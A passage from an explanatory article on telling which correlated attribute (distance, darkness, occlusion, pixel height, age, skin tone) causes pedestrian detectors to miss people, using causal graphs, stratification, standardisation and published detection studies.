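# Finding which attribute causes missed pedestrians when attributes are correlated

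## Why is it hard to tell which attribute causes a missed pedestrian?

Pedestrian detectors locate people in data from cameras or other sensors, and both automatic emergency braking and automated driving depend on them. Most detectors today are neural networks trained on images in which human annotators have drawn a box around each person. They miss people more often when those people are small in the image, far away, in the dark or partly hidden. It is hard to tell which of these conditions causes the misses because they tend to occur together. Someone walking along a country road at night, 70 m ahead of the car, is small in the image, dim, and perhaps half hidden by a parked van. If the detector misses this person, a table of miss rates by condition counts the miss under each condition that applies, so it doesn't show which one caused it.

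### What counts as a miss

A detector takes in an image and outputs rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score. It often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The evaluator then picks a confidence threshold, discards every box that scores below it, and compares the rest with the annotators' boxes. Evaluators usually measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) follows the common rule that an annotated pedestrian counts as found when a remaining box reaches an IoU above 0.5. An annotated pedestrian is missed when the detector gives no box that is both confident enough and well placed. The miss rate is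 the share of annotated pedestrians that the detector misses, and recall is the share it finds, so a detector with a recall of 0.85 misses 15% of the annotated pedestrians in the test set.

The number of misses depends on the chosen threshold. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) ran six detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, and chose for each the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms. These detectors place boxes in three dimensions, so a box counted as well placed if its centre lay within 2 m of the true one. The thresholds ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, and recall for pedestrians ranged from 0.52 to 0.85. Lower thresholds would have caught some of the missed pedestrians but produced more false alarms. Since no single threshold suits every use, pedestrian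 benchmarks often give a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

The overlap rule tolerates fewer pixels of position error for small pedestrians than for large ones. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the original. That shift is 7 px for a pedestrian 50 px tall and about 20 px wide, and 25 px for one 190 px tall with the same proportions. So a little of the link between small size and missed detections can come from the scoring rule, regardless of how the network processes the image.

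An attribute is a property of a pedestrian or scene that people can name, such as distance, occlusion or darkness. For each pedestrian in nuScenes, Kuznietsov and colleagues had the distance, speed, heading, box dimensions, posture, category (adult, child, worker or police officer) and a four-step visibility grade, and added the weather from the nearest station. A slice is the subset of test pedestrians who share certain attribute values, such as children, or people beyond 40 m after dark. Most benchmarks use the "reasonable" slice of CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes. This slice contains people at least 50 px tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues list ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 whose log-average miss rates on it range from 8.7% to 11.0%. On the "heavy" slice, where less than 65% of the person is visible, the nine detectors with published figures have rates from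 32.6% to 53.3%.

Occlusion probably causes much of a gap that size, but people in a slice defined by visibility may also differ from other people in other ways. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that does badly on one breed of dog. Dogs of that breed may be small, which is a fact about the breed, or most of them may have been photographed with a different camera, which has nothing to do with the breed. The score for the slice is the same either way. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) makes the more general point that error analysis after the fact leaves several environmental factors entangled and gives the analyst little control over any of them.

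### Why the cause matters

Correlation between attributes would do no harm if the goal were only to predict misses. But an engineer who wants fewer misses has to change something, and the right change depends on the cause. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of yellow fingertips. They predict gum disease quite well because smoking causes both, but cleaning them does not cure the disease.

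Most teams first respond to a weak slice by adding training images of it. This helps if the attribute that defines the slice is what makes the detector fail. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that otherwise the money is largely wasted, since the new images need not contain more of whatever the detector finds difficult. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) give an example where more data helped, in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They took a detector trained only on daytime images and tested it on EuroCity Persons, a dataset from 31 European cities. Its log-average miss rate was 14% by day and 20% at night. Further training on 4,000 real night images lowered the night rate to 14%, so much of the apparent effect of darkness came from the lack of night images in training. Some of the gap remained on the reasonable slice,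 where the rate was 4% by day and 11% at night, and the extra training lowered the night rate only to 7%. The day and night images also show different people in different places, so even the two 14% figures are not directly comparable.

If the images instead hold too little light for any amount of training to help, the sensor needs to change. An event camera, whose pixels each record changes in brightness instead of producing full images, works better in low light than an ordinary colour camera. In a test on low-light scenes, *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) reports that a detector working from events found 69% of persons, while one working from colour images found 38%. For persons smaller than 32 by 32 px, the figures were 30% and 3%. The event-based detector found many more of these small, dim people but still missed most of them, which suggests that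 darkness was only one cause. The two detectors were also different networks, so the sensor does not account for the whole gap. If the only cause had been too few pixels, a longer lens or a higher-resolution colour sensor would have been a better choice.

The same choice arises with LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one LiDAR detector over the same nuScenes scenes. Both found 28.4% of the pedestrians, LiDAR alone found another 20.8%, the camera alone found 13.7%, and neither found the remaining 37.1%. Adding LiDAR to a car with only a camera would help with the 20.8% but not with the 37.1%. Over all kinds of object, the share that neither detector found rose from 5.2% within 10 m to 58.3% beyond 50 m. Other pairs of detectors would divide the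 pedestrians differently.

Sometimes the right response to missed pedestrians is to restrict when the system may operate, rather than change its data or sensor. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, searched a driving simulator for scenes in which an automatic braking system failed to stop for a pedestrian. It failed with children, who appear small, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. Their framework allows a team to alter the system (its data, model, thresholds or control logic), restate the requirement, or narrow the operating conditions. They interpreted failures in extreme fog as a sign that the stated operating conditions were too broad. But if the actual cause were a weakness in detecting children, a team that blamed the fog would forbid driving in fog, and the system would still miss children in clear weather.

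### Seeing a difference and making one

All of these decisions depend on an old distinction in statistics, which can be written in Judea Pearl's notation. P(miss | dark) is the share of pedestrians the detector misses among those who were in the dark when the camera passed. Anyone with a test set can compute it by sorting the pedestrians by lighting. P(miss | do(dark)) is the share the detector would miss if someone made every scene dark and changed nothing else except what darkness itself alters. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) places the first at the level of association and the second at the level of intervention, and holds that passive observation alone never yields the second, however large the dataset. Estimating the second requires either an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

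A woman in a grey coat stands at the kerb, 40 m from the car, with a litter bin in front of her shins. The detector is run on two versions of this scene, one at noon and one at midnight, that are otherwise identical. If it finds her at noon and misses her at midnight, darkness caused the miss. If it finds her in both versions or misses her in both, darkness made no difference. In another scene, the detector might miss the pedestrian only in the lighter version, because of glare from the low sun or a confusing shadow. The average causal effect of darkness is the mean change in missed detections when darkness goes from one value to another for every pedestrian in the test set. Here, it is the miss rate over all the midnight versions minus the miss rate over all the noon versions.

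The camera passed the woman once, at one hour, so the recorded data don't include the outcome for her in different light. Bashir and colleagues call estimating such missing outcomes the central challenge of causal inference. The data do include other people at other hours, but those people differ from her in more than the lighting.

For example, suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians nearer than 30 m and 40% of those farther away, both by day and at night, so darkness has no effect. Suppose also that the daytime recordings come from city streets, where 80% of pedestrians are near, and the night recordings come from country roads, where 30% are. The miss rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% by day and 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31% at night. P(miss | dark) is almost twice P(miss | light), but P(miss | do(dark)) equals P(miss | do(light)), because darkening a scene doesn't change how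 far away the pedestrians are. A larger test set would only make the 16% and 31% estimates more precise.

### Building the causal graph

To tell which comparisons are misleading, an analyst has to write down which attributes influence which. The standard tool is a causal graph, a drawing in which each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect, and the arrows never form a loop. The analyst uses knowledge of optics, roads and cameras to decide where the arrows go. Leaving out an arrow matters as much as drawing one, because the analyst is then claiming that one variable has no direct influence on another.

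Begin with size, where the physics is exact. A simple camera without lens distortion follows the pinhole relation

h = fH / Z,

where h is the person's height in the image in pixels, f the focal length expressed in pixels, H the person's stature in metres and Z the distance in metres. Take f = 2,000 px. An adult of 1.7 m at 68 m is 2,000 × 1.7 / 68 = 50 px tall. A child of 1.1 m at 44 m is 2,000 × 1.1 / 44 = 50 px tall as well. (The focal length is realistic: Feifel and colleagues put a 1.7 m pedestrian at 22 m, roughly the stopping distance from 30 km/h, at about 190 px in their camera, which implies a value of the same order.) The relation also runs backwards. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, estimate distance from the height of a pedestrian's box by assuming a stature of 1.83 m, and someone much shorter would fool that estimate. So two arrows point into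 pixel height, one from distance and one from stature, and a third runs from pixel height to missed detection. With fewer pixels the network has less to go on.

By day, the sun lights a pedestrian equally well at 20 m and at 70 m. At night, on an unlit road, the light comes from the headlamps and falls off roughly with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian in the beam at 68 m receives about a quarter of the light they would receive at 34 m. Dipped beams also point downwards, so their reach depends on how they are aimed. *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (2023) imitates night driving by darkening the pixels of an image with distance, except in a region in front of the car that represents the headlight beam. The paper acknowledges that this model is crude, but it shows that a pedestrian close to the car and off to one side can be in deeper darkness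 than one farther ahead. Clothing also affects how much light a pedestrian reflects. *Research Regarding Different Types of Headlights on Selected Passenger Vehicles*, which sets out a method for measuring how far dipped headlights light the road, excludes test persons in white, black or reflective clothes because white reflects the light and black absorbs it.

Low light causes missed detections by degrading the image. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) reports that contrast drops, familiar features disappear and noise becomes severe, and George and colleagues also list glare. If the camera compensates with a longer exposure, the image can also have motion blur, so exposure is itself a linked cause. The graph therefore has arrows from time of day and distance to the light on the pedestrian, from that light to noise, blur and contrast, and from those three to missed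 detection.

In an early failure analysis, *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) noticed that the small people in their images were also often blurred and badly exposed. They suspected that blur or poor contrast might be the real reason detectors missed them. They measured size, blur and contrast for each detection, found no correlation between low scores and either blur or low contrast, and concluded that the real difficulty was the small number of pixels. This conclusion is reasonable for the 2015 detector they studied, but it rests on correlations across people of different sizes. Such a correlation can be near zero even when blur or contrast has an effect among people of equal size.

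Occlusion has two main sources. Feifel and colleagues separate environmental occlusion, by cars, signs or vegetation, from crowd occlusion, by other pedestrians, and use an "ambiguous" class for people hidden by both. Crowding therefore causes occlusion. In most streets distance does too, because a car's camera points almost horizontally and more objects can come between it and a person who is farther away. In KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, occluded pedestrians are farther away on average than visible ones.

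A type of occlusion can be present in many misses because it is common, even if it makes detection no harder than other types do. *Repulsion Loss* (2017) reports that crowd occlusion was present in nearly 60% of the misses among partly occluded pedestrians in its test set, and calls it a main obstacle. Yet the log-average miss rate was 19.1% for crowd-occluded pedestrians and 18.6% for all the partly occluded pedestrians. These rates are so close that the 60% must mostly reflect how many of the occluded pedestrians were in crowds. The paper has better evidence that crowds pose a difficulty of their own. Lowering the confidence threshold raised crowd occlusion's share of the misses from 60.7% to 69.2%, so misses in crowds were harder to recover than the others.

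Distance, darkness and crowding all depend on where and when a recording team drives, so the choice of roads and hours shifts several attributes at once. Country roads have few lamps, few crowds and long sight lines, so in a dataset of country roads darkness will go along with distance. A shopping street on a winter evening is dark and crowded, with most people close to the car, so in a dataset of such streets darkness will go along with occlusion. Two teams using these different datasets could therefore measure the same detector honestly and blame different attributes.

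The training set also influences detection, but it is hard to place in the graph. Attribute values that are rare on the road are usually rare in the training images too. George and colleagues note that labelled night images are much scarcer than daytime ones in EuroCity Persons. Zhang and colleagues guessed that their detector scored cyclists and people seen from the side so low because the training set consisted mostly of people walking along the pavement parallel to the car. The training set is constant for a finished detector, since making a test scene dark does not change what the network has learned. But it determines the strength of the arrows, so any effect of darkness is specific to the detector being tested. A detector with another training history would have the same graph, with a weaker or stronger arrow from noise to missed detection.

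Put together, the graph looks like this:

```
road type, recording time           →  distance, darkness, crowding
stature, distance                   →  pixel height
darkness, distance, clothing        →  light on the pedestrian
light on the pedestrian             →  noise, blur, contrast
distance, crowding                  →  occlusion
pixel height, noise, blur,
contrast, occlusion                 →  missed detection
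```

The diagram is simplified. It omits rain and any direct arrow from stature to missed detection, although children differ from adults in proportions and movement as well as height. Anyone who thinks that arrow belongs can add it, and a disagreement about a particular arrow is easier to settle than one about "the cause".

### Common causes and intermediate steps

A confounder is a common cause of the attribute under study and of missed detections, which creates or distorts the association between them. In the invented example above, road type was the confounder. It determined both how dark the recordings were and how far away people stood, and distance affected how often the detector missed them. Darkness and misses therefore rose together, although neither caused the other. In a case like this, comparing dark and light scenes in which people stand equally far away separates the effect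 of darkness from that of distance.

A mediator is a variable through which an attribute acts. Pixel height is a mediator of distance because moving a person back makes them smaller in the image, which makes a miss more likely. Asking whether distance or size causes a miss is therefore a different kind of question from the one about darkness, since distance causes misses largely through size and the two are not rival explanations. An analyst who corrects for size removes a large part of the effect they wanted to measure.

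Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes total effects from direct effects. The total effect is the whole change that an attribute produces when someone sets it from outside. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through a named mediator. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education research, gives a small linear example. A cause acts on an outcome directly with strength 0.35; it also acts on a mediator with strength 0.2, and the mediator acts on the outcome with strength 0.65. The total effect is 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48. Adding the mediator to the regression lowers the coefficient of the cause to 0.35. Both numbers are correct, but 0.35 is only the direct effect, so reading it as the whole harm understates the harm.

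The same primer likens the matter to the chain rule of calculus, and for distance the chain rule can be written out. Let M be the probability of a miss. Then

dM/dZ = ∂M/∂Z + (∂M/∂h)(dh/dZ), with dh/dZ = −fH/Z² = −h/Z.

The left side is the total effect of one more metre of distance. The first term on the right is the direct effect with pixel height held constant, and the second is the effect through pixel height. No single number describes the effect of distance, because it depends on how far away the pedestrian already is. For a 1.7 m adult and f = 2,000 px, one more metre reduces pixel height by 8.5 px at 20 m and by about 0.7 px at 68 m. But the adult is 170 px tall at 20 m and only 50 px tall at 68 m, where each lost pixel may matter more, so it is hard to say without data at which distance an extra metre harms detection most.

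The child at 44 m and the adult at 68 m are both 50 px tall, but they differ in more than distance. A cleaner way to change distance while holding size fixed is to change the lens. If we photograph the same adult at 44 m with f = 2,000 px and at 68 m with f of about 3,090 px, the adult is 77 px tall both times. On a clear day with nothing in between, the two images of the person would be nearly identical, and a detector that uses only pixels would probably respond to them in the same way. The direct effect of distance would be close to zero, and putting more pixels on the person would fully solve the problem. At night the person at 68 m would still receive less light, and in a busy street they would still stand behind more things, so a direct effect would remain and a longer lens would solve only part of the problem. It can therefore be worth estimating the direct effect, but its size depends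 on which mediators we name. If we name light and occlusion along with size, hardly any direct effect of distance is left, because every attribute must reach the detector through the image.

Pearl distinguishes two ways of holding the mediator, here pixel height, fixed. The controlled direct effect sets it to one chosen value for everyone. For example, all pedestrians are 50 px tall, and we compare 44 m with 68 m. The natural direct effect keeps it, for each individual, at the value it had before the change. The adult stays at 77 px and the child at 50 px, their heights at 44 m, when both move to 68 m. The two effects are equal if the system is purely linear, but detectors are unlikely to be. Noise that obscures a 50 px pedestrian may barely affect a 190 px one, and then the controlled effect depends on the pixel height the analyst picks. When one attribute's effect depends on the value of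 another, the two attributes interact. Cao and colleagues found a strong interaction in a related problem, explaining when camera and LiDAR detectors disagree. Distance and the number of laser points on the object together carried more weight in their analysis than the object's direction.

Darkness can mean the hour of the night or the amount of light that falls on the pedestrian. Distance doesn't affect the hour, and the two are associated only through things like road type and recording time. On an unlit road, however, distance does affect how much light falls on the pedestrian. Distance also raises the miss rate through pixel height, so it is a confounder when estimating the effect of dim light, and the analyst has to hold it constant. Dim light is in turn a mediator of distance's effect, so an analyst who wants the total effect of distance has to let the light vary. Both analyses use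 the same variables and data, so the choice between them can't be made by a statistical routine unless someone first states the question.

### Who is in the data

Selection bias is a distortion in a comparison that arises because inclusion in the analysis depends on both the attribute and the outcome. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains it with a third kind of variable, the collider, which has two arrows pointing to it in a causal diagram. Presence in the sample is a collider when both the attribute and the outcome, or things associated with them, affect it. Unlike a confounder, which distorts a comparison if the analyst ignores it, a collider distorts the comparison if the analyst holds it fixed. Studying only the people in the sample holds presence in the sample fixed.

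Analysing only the pedestrians whom the detector found can make an attribute look less harmful than it is. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a method for recognising occluded pedestrians on the detector's own matched boxes. Their detector missed 27% of the largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of the fully visible ones, so, as they point out, the occluded people left in the test were the easier cases. On the matched boxes, the method ranked a heavily occluded person above a visible one 90.9% of the time. When all annotated pedestrians were included, the figure was 88.8%. That test also used annotated boxes instead of predicted ones, but this change can account for at most one point of the two-point drop. The effect of leaving out missed pedestrians was small here, but it could be larger when the outcome under study is the miss itself. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who studied how well a network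 outlines pedestrians in simulated scenes, kept only people with an IoU above zero and within a distance limit of 100. They set the distance limit because finding anyone beyond it is mostly chance. But their selection also removed people whom the network missed entirely, so any attribute that causes complete misses will look milder in the remaining data.

A pedestrian so dark that no annotator drew a box would be left out of the test set before any detector runs, and so could not be counted as missed. *ShadowWolf* (2025), a system for finding wolves in camera-trap pictures, scored better on night pictures than on daytime ones, although darkness would be expected to make detection harder. The paper attributes this to the camera's infrared lamp, which reaches only 15 m. Daytime pictures include distant wolves, which are hard to find. At night those wolves do not show up in the picture, so,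 like the unannotated pedestrian, they are not counted as missed.

The rule for forming a standard slice can itself correlate attributes. The reasonable subset excludes everyone shorter than 50 px, and pixel height is a collider because it depends on both stature and distance. With a focal length of 2,000 px, the rule removes 1.1 m children beyond 44 m but keeps 1.7 m adults out to 68 m. Between 44 and 68 m, the slice therefore contains adults but hardly any small children, while the nearer group includes both. If the detector has trouble with children for reasons other than their size, comparing near and far pedestrians in this slice will make distance look less harmful than it is.

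## What does comparing pedestrians within similar groups show?

When night pedestrians stand farther away than daytime ones, an analyst can compare night and daytime pedestrians who are at about the same distance. The simplest method is stratification, in which the analyst sorts pedestrians into groups, called strata, where the confounder (here, distance) is nearly constant, then compares night and day miss rates within each group. This requires only counting, with no model of how distance affects the detector.

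### A worked example

Take an invented test set of 2,000 pedestrians, half of them recorded by day and half at night.

| | Near | Far | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40 of 800 missed (5%) | 60 of 200 missed (30%) | 100 of 1,000 missed (10.0%) |
| Night | 21 of 300 missed (7%) | 238 of 700 missed (34%) | 259 of 1,000 missed (25.9%) |
| Gap | 2 points | 4 points | 15.9 points |

The raw gap between night and day is 15.9 percentage points, but the gap is only 2 points among near pedestrians and 4 among far ones. Most of the raw gap exists because 70% of night pedestrians are far away, compared with 20% of daytime ones.

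To get one figure from the two strata, the analyst can use direct standardisation, which gives day and night the same mix of distances:

R(a) = Σₛ P(s) × P(miss | a, s)

Here a is the lighting, s is the stratum, and P(s) is the share of all pedestrians who fall in that stratum. Of the 2,000 pedestrians, 1,100 are near (55%) and 900 are far (45%). The standardised rates are therefore

day: 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 16.25%

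night: 0.55 × 7% + 0.45 × 34% = 19.15%

and the gap between them is 2.9 points. The other 13 points came from the difference in distance. If distance is the only confounder, R(night) equals P(miss | do(night)), and 2.9 points is the average causal effect of darkness in this test set. If road type or clothing also differs between day and night within a stratum, 2.9 points is a fairer comparison than 15.9 but still not the effect.

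The average gap depends on which group's mix of distances is used to weight it. With the night pedestrians' mix, the gap is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 points, which is what darkness added for the people who were out at night. With the daytime mix, it is 2.4 points. The figures differ because darkness and distance interact, with darkness adding more misses among far pedestrians.

Another common choice is the Mantel–Haenszel estimate. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) traces this form of it to Greenland and Robins in 1985. It weights each stratum by n₁n₀/n, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pedestrians with and without the attribute and n is their sum. The near stratum gets a weight of 300 × 800 / 1,100 = 218 and the far one 700 × 200 / 900 = 156, so the estimate is (218 × 2 + 156 × 4) / 374, or about 2.8 points. Strata get more weight when they are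 large and evenly divided between day and night, and this weighting keeps the estimate usable when there are many strata with few people in each.

Textbooks usually present the Mantel–Haenszel figure as an estimate of one gap that all strata share. According to *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), it can also be read as an average over strata whose gaps differ. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect* (2026) points out that this average generally differs from the one weighted by stratum size when the split between the two groups varies across strata. The split hardly varies in a randomised trial but can vary a great deal in driving data, and here night pedestrians make up 27% of the near stratum and 78% of the far one. The two averages are close in this example only because the gaps in the two strata, 2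 and 4 points, are close.

Standardising also makes the result less certain. If the 2,000 pedestrians are independent of one another, the 95% interval is about 12.6 to 19.2 points for the raw gap and about −0.8 to 6.6 points for the standardised gap, so this test set can't rule out that darkness has no effect. The main source of uncertainty is the group of far pedestrians in daylight, because it contains only 200 people but its miss rate gets 45% of the weight in the standardised daytime rate.

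Comparing within groups can even reverse the result. Suppose the detector missed only 4% of near and 28% of far pedestrians at night. It would then do better at night than by day at both distances, but its overall night miss rate would be 20.8%, still twice the daytime rate. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The miss rates alone don't show which comparison to trust. Here the comparison within distance groups is better because distance is a confounder of darkness. If the analyst instead wanted to know how much harm distance does, the overall comparison would be better than one within pixel-height groups, because pixel height is a mediator.

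### Is it occlusion or distance?

Occluded pedestrians in KITTI are 16.9 m away on average, and fully visible ones 13.2 m, so anything that varies with distance will appear related to occlusion. Onyenweaku and colleagues had to rule this out for their occlusion score, which multiplies the height of a pedestrian's box by the smallest depth that a network estimates inside it. For a fully visible person, the height falls as the depth rises, so the product stays about the same at any distance. If a parked car hides part of the person, the smallest depth is the car's, and the product is lower.

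They measured success by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen occluded pedestrian as more occluded than a randomly chosen visible one. Random ranking would give 0.5. They then repeated the test within bands of distance, and did the same with true distance in place of the score. The table gives their results for heavy occlusion.

| Distance band | Heavily occluded people | AUC of the score | AUC of distance alone |
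|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 10 | 0.917 | 0.594 |
| 10–20 m | 55 | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 41 | 0.925 | 0.469 |
| All distances | 107 | 0.909 | 0.624 |

Distance alone does better than chance over the whole set but is close to chance within the distance bands. The score does about as well within the bands as overall, so it isn't simply measuring distance. The evidence is weakest in the nearest band, which has only ten heavily occluded people and a 95% interval of 0.843 to 0.971.

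The researchers also deliberately worsened the score by adding a constant error to the depth readings, so that the score partly measured distance. A 4 m error lowered the overall AUC from 0.909 to 0.876 but lowered the AUC in the weakest band from 0.894 to 0.800, so most of the damage would not be visible from the overall figure alone.

This study tests how well a score indicates occlusion, not whether occlusion causes misses. The results within distance bands also exclude pedestrians the detector missed, although including all 709 annotated pedestrians lowered the overall AUC only to 0.888. The detector missed 3% of visible, 10% of partly occluded and 27% of largely occluded pedestrians, but these rates combine all distances. The average distance difference of 3.7 m probably explains little of this gap, but miss rates within the same bands are needed to show how much.

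### Which hidden part of the body matters?

Early studies of misses did little to separate occlusion from other difficulties. In their 2016 failure analysis, Zhang and colleagues sorted 148 misses by hand and put each into exactly one category, so a person who was both small and occluded counted under only one. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, objected that KITTI's three occlusion labels are subjective and that people with those labels also differ in size, distance and lighting. They assembled 820 pedestrians, graded from 0 to 99% occluded, with at least 55 people in each ten-point step, and ran seven detectors on them. The detectors found a markedly smaller share of people once more than half of the body was hidden. These detectors are now old, and the results are broken down only by occlusion and head visibility, so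 any difference in size or lighting between the steps still affects them.

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, asked which part of the body matters most for detection. They used 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 px from a version of EuroCity Persons in which annotators had marked 17 body parts on each person, such as the left ankle and the right eye, and noted whether each was hidden. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was higher when a body part was hidden than when it was visible, by an average of 21.1 percentage points for ankles, knees and hips, 12.2 for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and nose. The difference varied widely between detectors. For the left ankle, it was about 6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN, the most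 accurate of the eight, and about 33 for the largest YOLOv12.

The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

The study controlled only for size, by repeating the analysis on the taller half of the pedestrians, those above 110 px. No gap changed direction, the pose gaps changed by less than 1.5 points, and the paper reports that the joint gaps were similarly stable, so the smallest pedestrians do not explain the gaps. But the taller half still includes people of very different sizes, and the study did not hold lighting, the other joints or the total amount of occlusion constant.

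The most important limitation is the lack of a control for total occlusion. A parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too, and often their hips, but a wrist can be hidden behind the person's own back while the rest of the body stays visible. So people with a hidden ankle probably have more of their body hidden, on average, than people with a hidden wrist. The larger gap for the lower body may therefore partly reflect how much was hidden rather than which part. Comparing people with the same number of hidden joints would help separate these effects.

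The small gap for the head has a similar problem, because the annotators also marked a joint as hidden when the person's own body covered it. About 30% of the pedestrians have their backs to the camera. Many of them count as having hidden eyes although nothing stands in front of them, and detectors find people more easily from behind than from the front. The 4.7-point gap therefore probably understates the harm when an object covers someone's head. Gilroy and colleagues compared people with visible and hidden heads at the same level of occlusion. Performance fell as occlusion rose in both groups, and they concluded that the detectors they tested did not depend on seeing the head.

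### Age and skin tone

Studies of whether detectors miss some groups of people more than others have the same difficulty, since the groups can differ in size or lighting. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 33 detection methods on photographs of pedestrians and found that 27 of them, including the 24 most accurate, missed children more often than adults. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times as high. To keep small boxes from explaining the result, the study used only people who were near the camera and at most partly occluded. That sets a minimum size, but children above it are still shorter than adults at the same distance. The test set also had only about 40 children, and the agreement among methods does not make up for this because they were all tested on the same children.

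Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled many more people, including 591 children, and ran eight detectors on four sets of street images. In a later version of the paper, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap was 22.5 points in daytime images and 25.5 points in night-time images.

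The overall gap between the miss rates for children and adults is smaller than the gap in either day or night images alone. This can happen only if the two groups have different mixes of day and night images. The published rates imply that about 12% of the children but 26% of the adults were in night images, where detectors miss both groups more often. Giving both groups the same mix removes this difference and raises the gap to about 23 points. The gap is larger at night than by day, but this is weaker evidence that darkness makes children especially hard to detect. Only about 70 children appear in the night images, so the standard error of their miss rate is close to 6 points for a single detector.

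Li and colleagues suggest that size explains the difference in how often children and adults are missed, and show that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes. But they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally tall. The gap remained when they randomly removed up to 80% of the adults. This addresses the concern that adults greatly outnumber children, but the remaining adults are, on average, as tall and as well lit as before, so the test does not address confounding by size or lighting.

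Size is a mediator, so whether to hold it constant depends on the question. Comparing children and adults at equal distance shows whether a child on a crossing is in more danger than an adult, while comparing them at equal pixel height shows whether anything besides size makes children harder to detect. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closer to the first comparison. Its simulated runs each used one type of pedestrian and one kind of weather. Detection was worse for children throughout, but gender and skin tone made little difference.

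Lighting is an obvious possible explanation for differences in detection by skin tone. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in BDD100K, a set of American driving images. It used average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. When a box needed an IoU of 0.75 to count, the mean over eight models was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it was 92.0% and 91.4%. So the detectors placed boxes less precisely around darker-skinned people but were hardly more likely to miss them.

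Wilson and colleagues then looked for other explanations. They had included only boxes of at least 10,000 square pixels, which corresponds to a person roughly 160 px tall, because annotators could not agree on skin tone in smaller ones. Leaving out occluded people widened the gap slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. They also tested one detector separately by day and at night. Its gap was 5.5 points by day, close to the 6.3 points on the full set. At night the gap reversed, and darker-skinned people did better by 11.5 points, but the night images included only 15 of them. The paper's formula gives a sampling error of about 45 points for a group that small, so the reversal means very little. Lighting could not have explained much of the overall gap, since 17% of the darker-skinned and 19% of the lighter-skinned people were in night images.

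The first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 points more often. In the later version, with the same number of labelled people in each group, detectors missed lighter-skinned people 0.4 points more often, and the difference was not significant by day or at night. The overall gender gap was also small, with women missed 1.2 points more often, but the gap was 0.1 points by day and 3.4 at night. A small average can hide a larger gap in one stratum, so it helps to check each stratum before combining them.

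### When the strata are too wide, too narrow or empty

Stratification removes a confounder only to the extent that the confounder is constant within each stratum. In the worked example, the "far" stratum might cover 30 to 80 m. Suppose its daytime pedestrians are 40 m away on average and its night pedestrians 48 m, and each extra metre adds half a percentage point to the miss rate. Distance alone would then produce the whole 4-point gap between day and night.

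In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they measured the effect of light. They sorted people in real images into ten bins by the amount of light the sensor had recorded inside each box. Mean average precision, which averages over several overlap thresholds, stayed between 0.28 and 0.35 and was no worse in the dark bins. But very dimly lit people were rare, so the darkest bin covered a more than tenfold range of light. Each bin also contained people of all sizes, and the score ranged from 0.11 for the smallest people to 0.57 for the largest. Pais and colleagues averaged over size to weaken its influence, but averaging removes confounding only if every bin has the same mix of sizes. When they instead darkened images of the same 500 well-lit people, and raised the camera gain to compensate, the score fell from about 0.30 to 0.20 at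 the lowest light level found in the real data.

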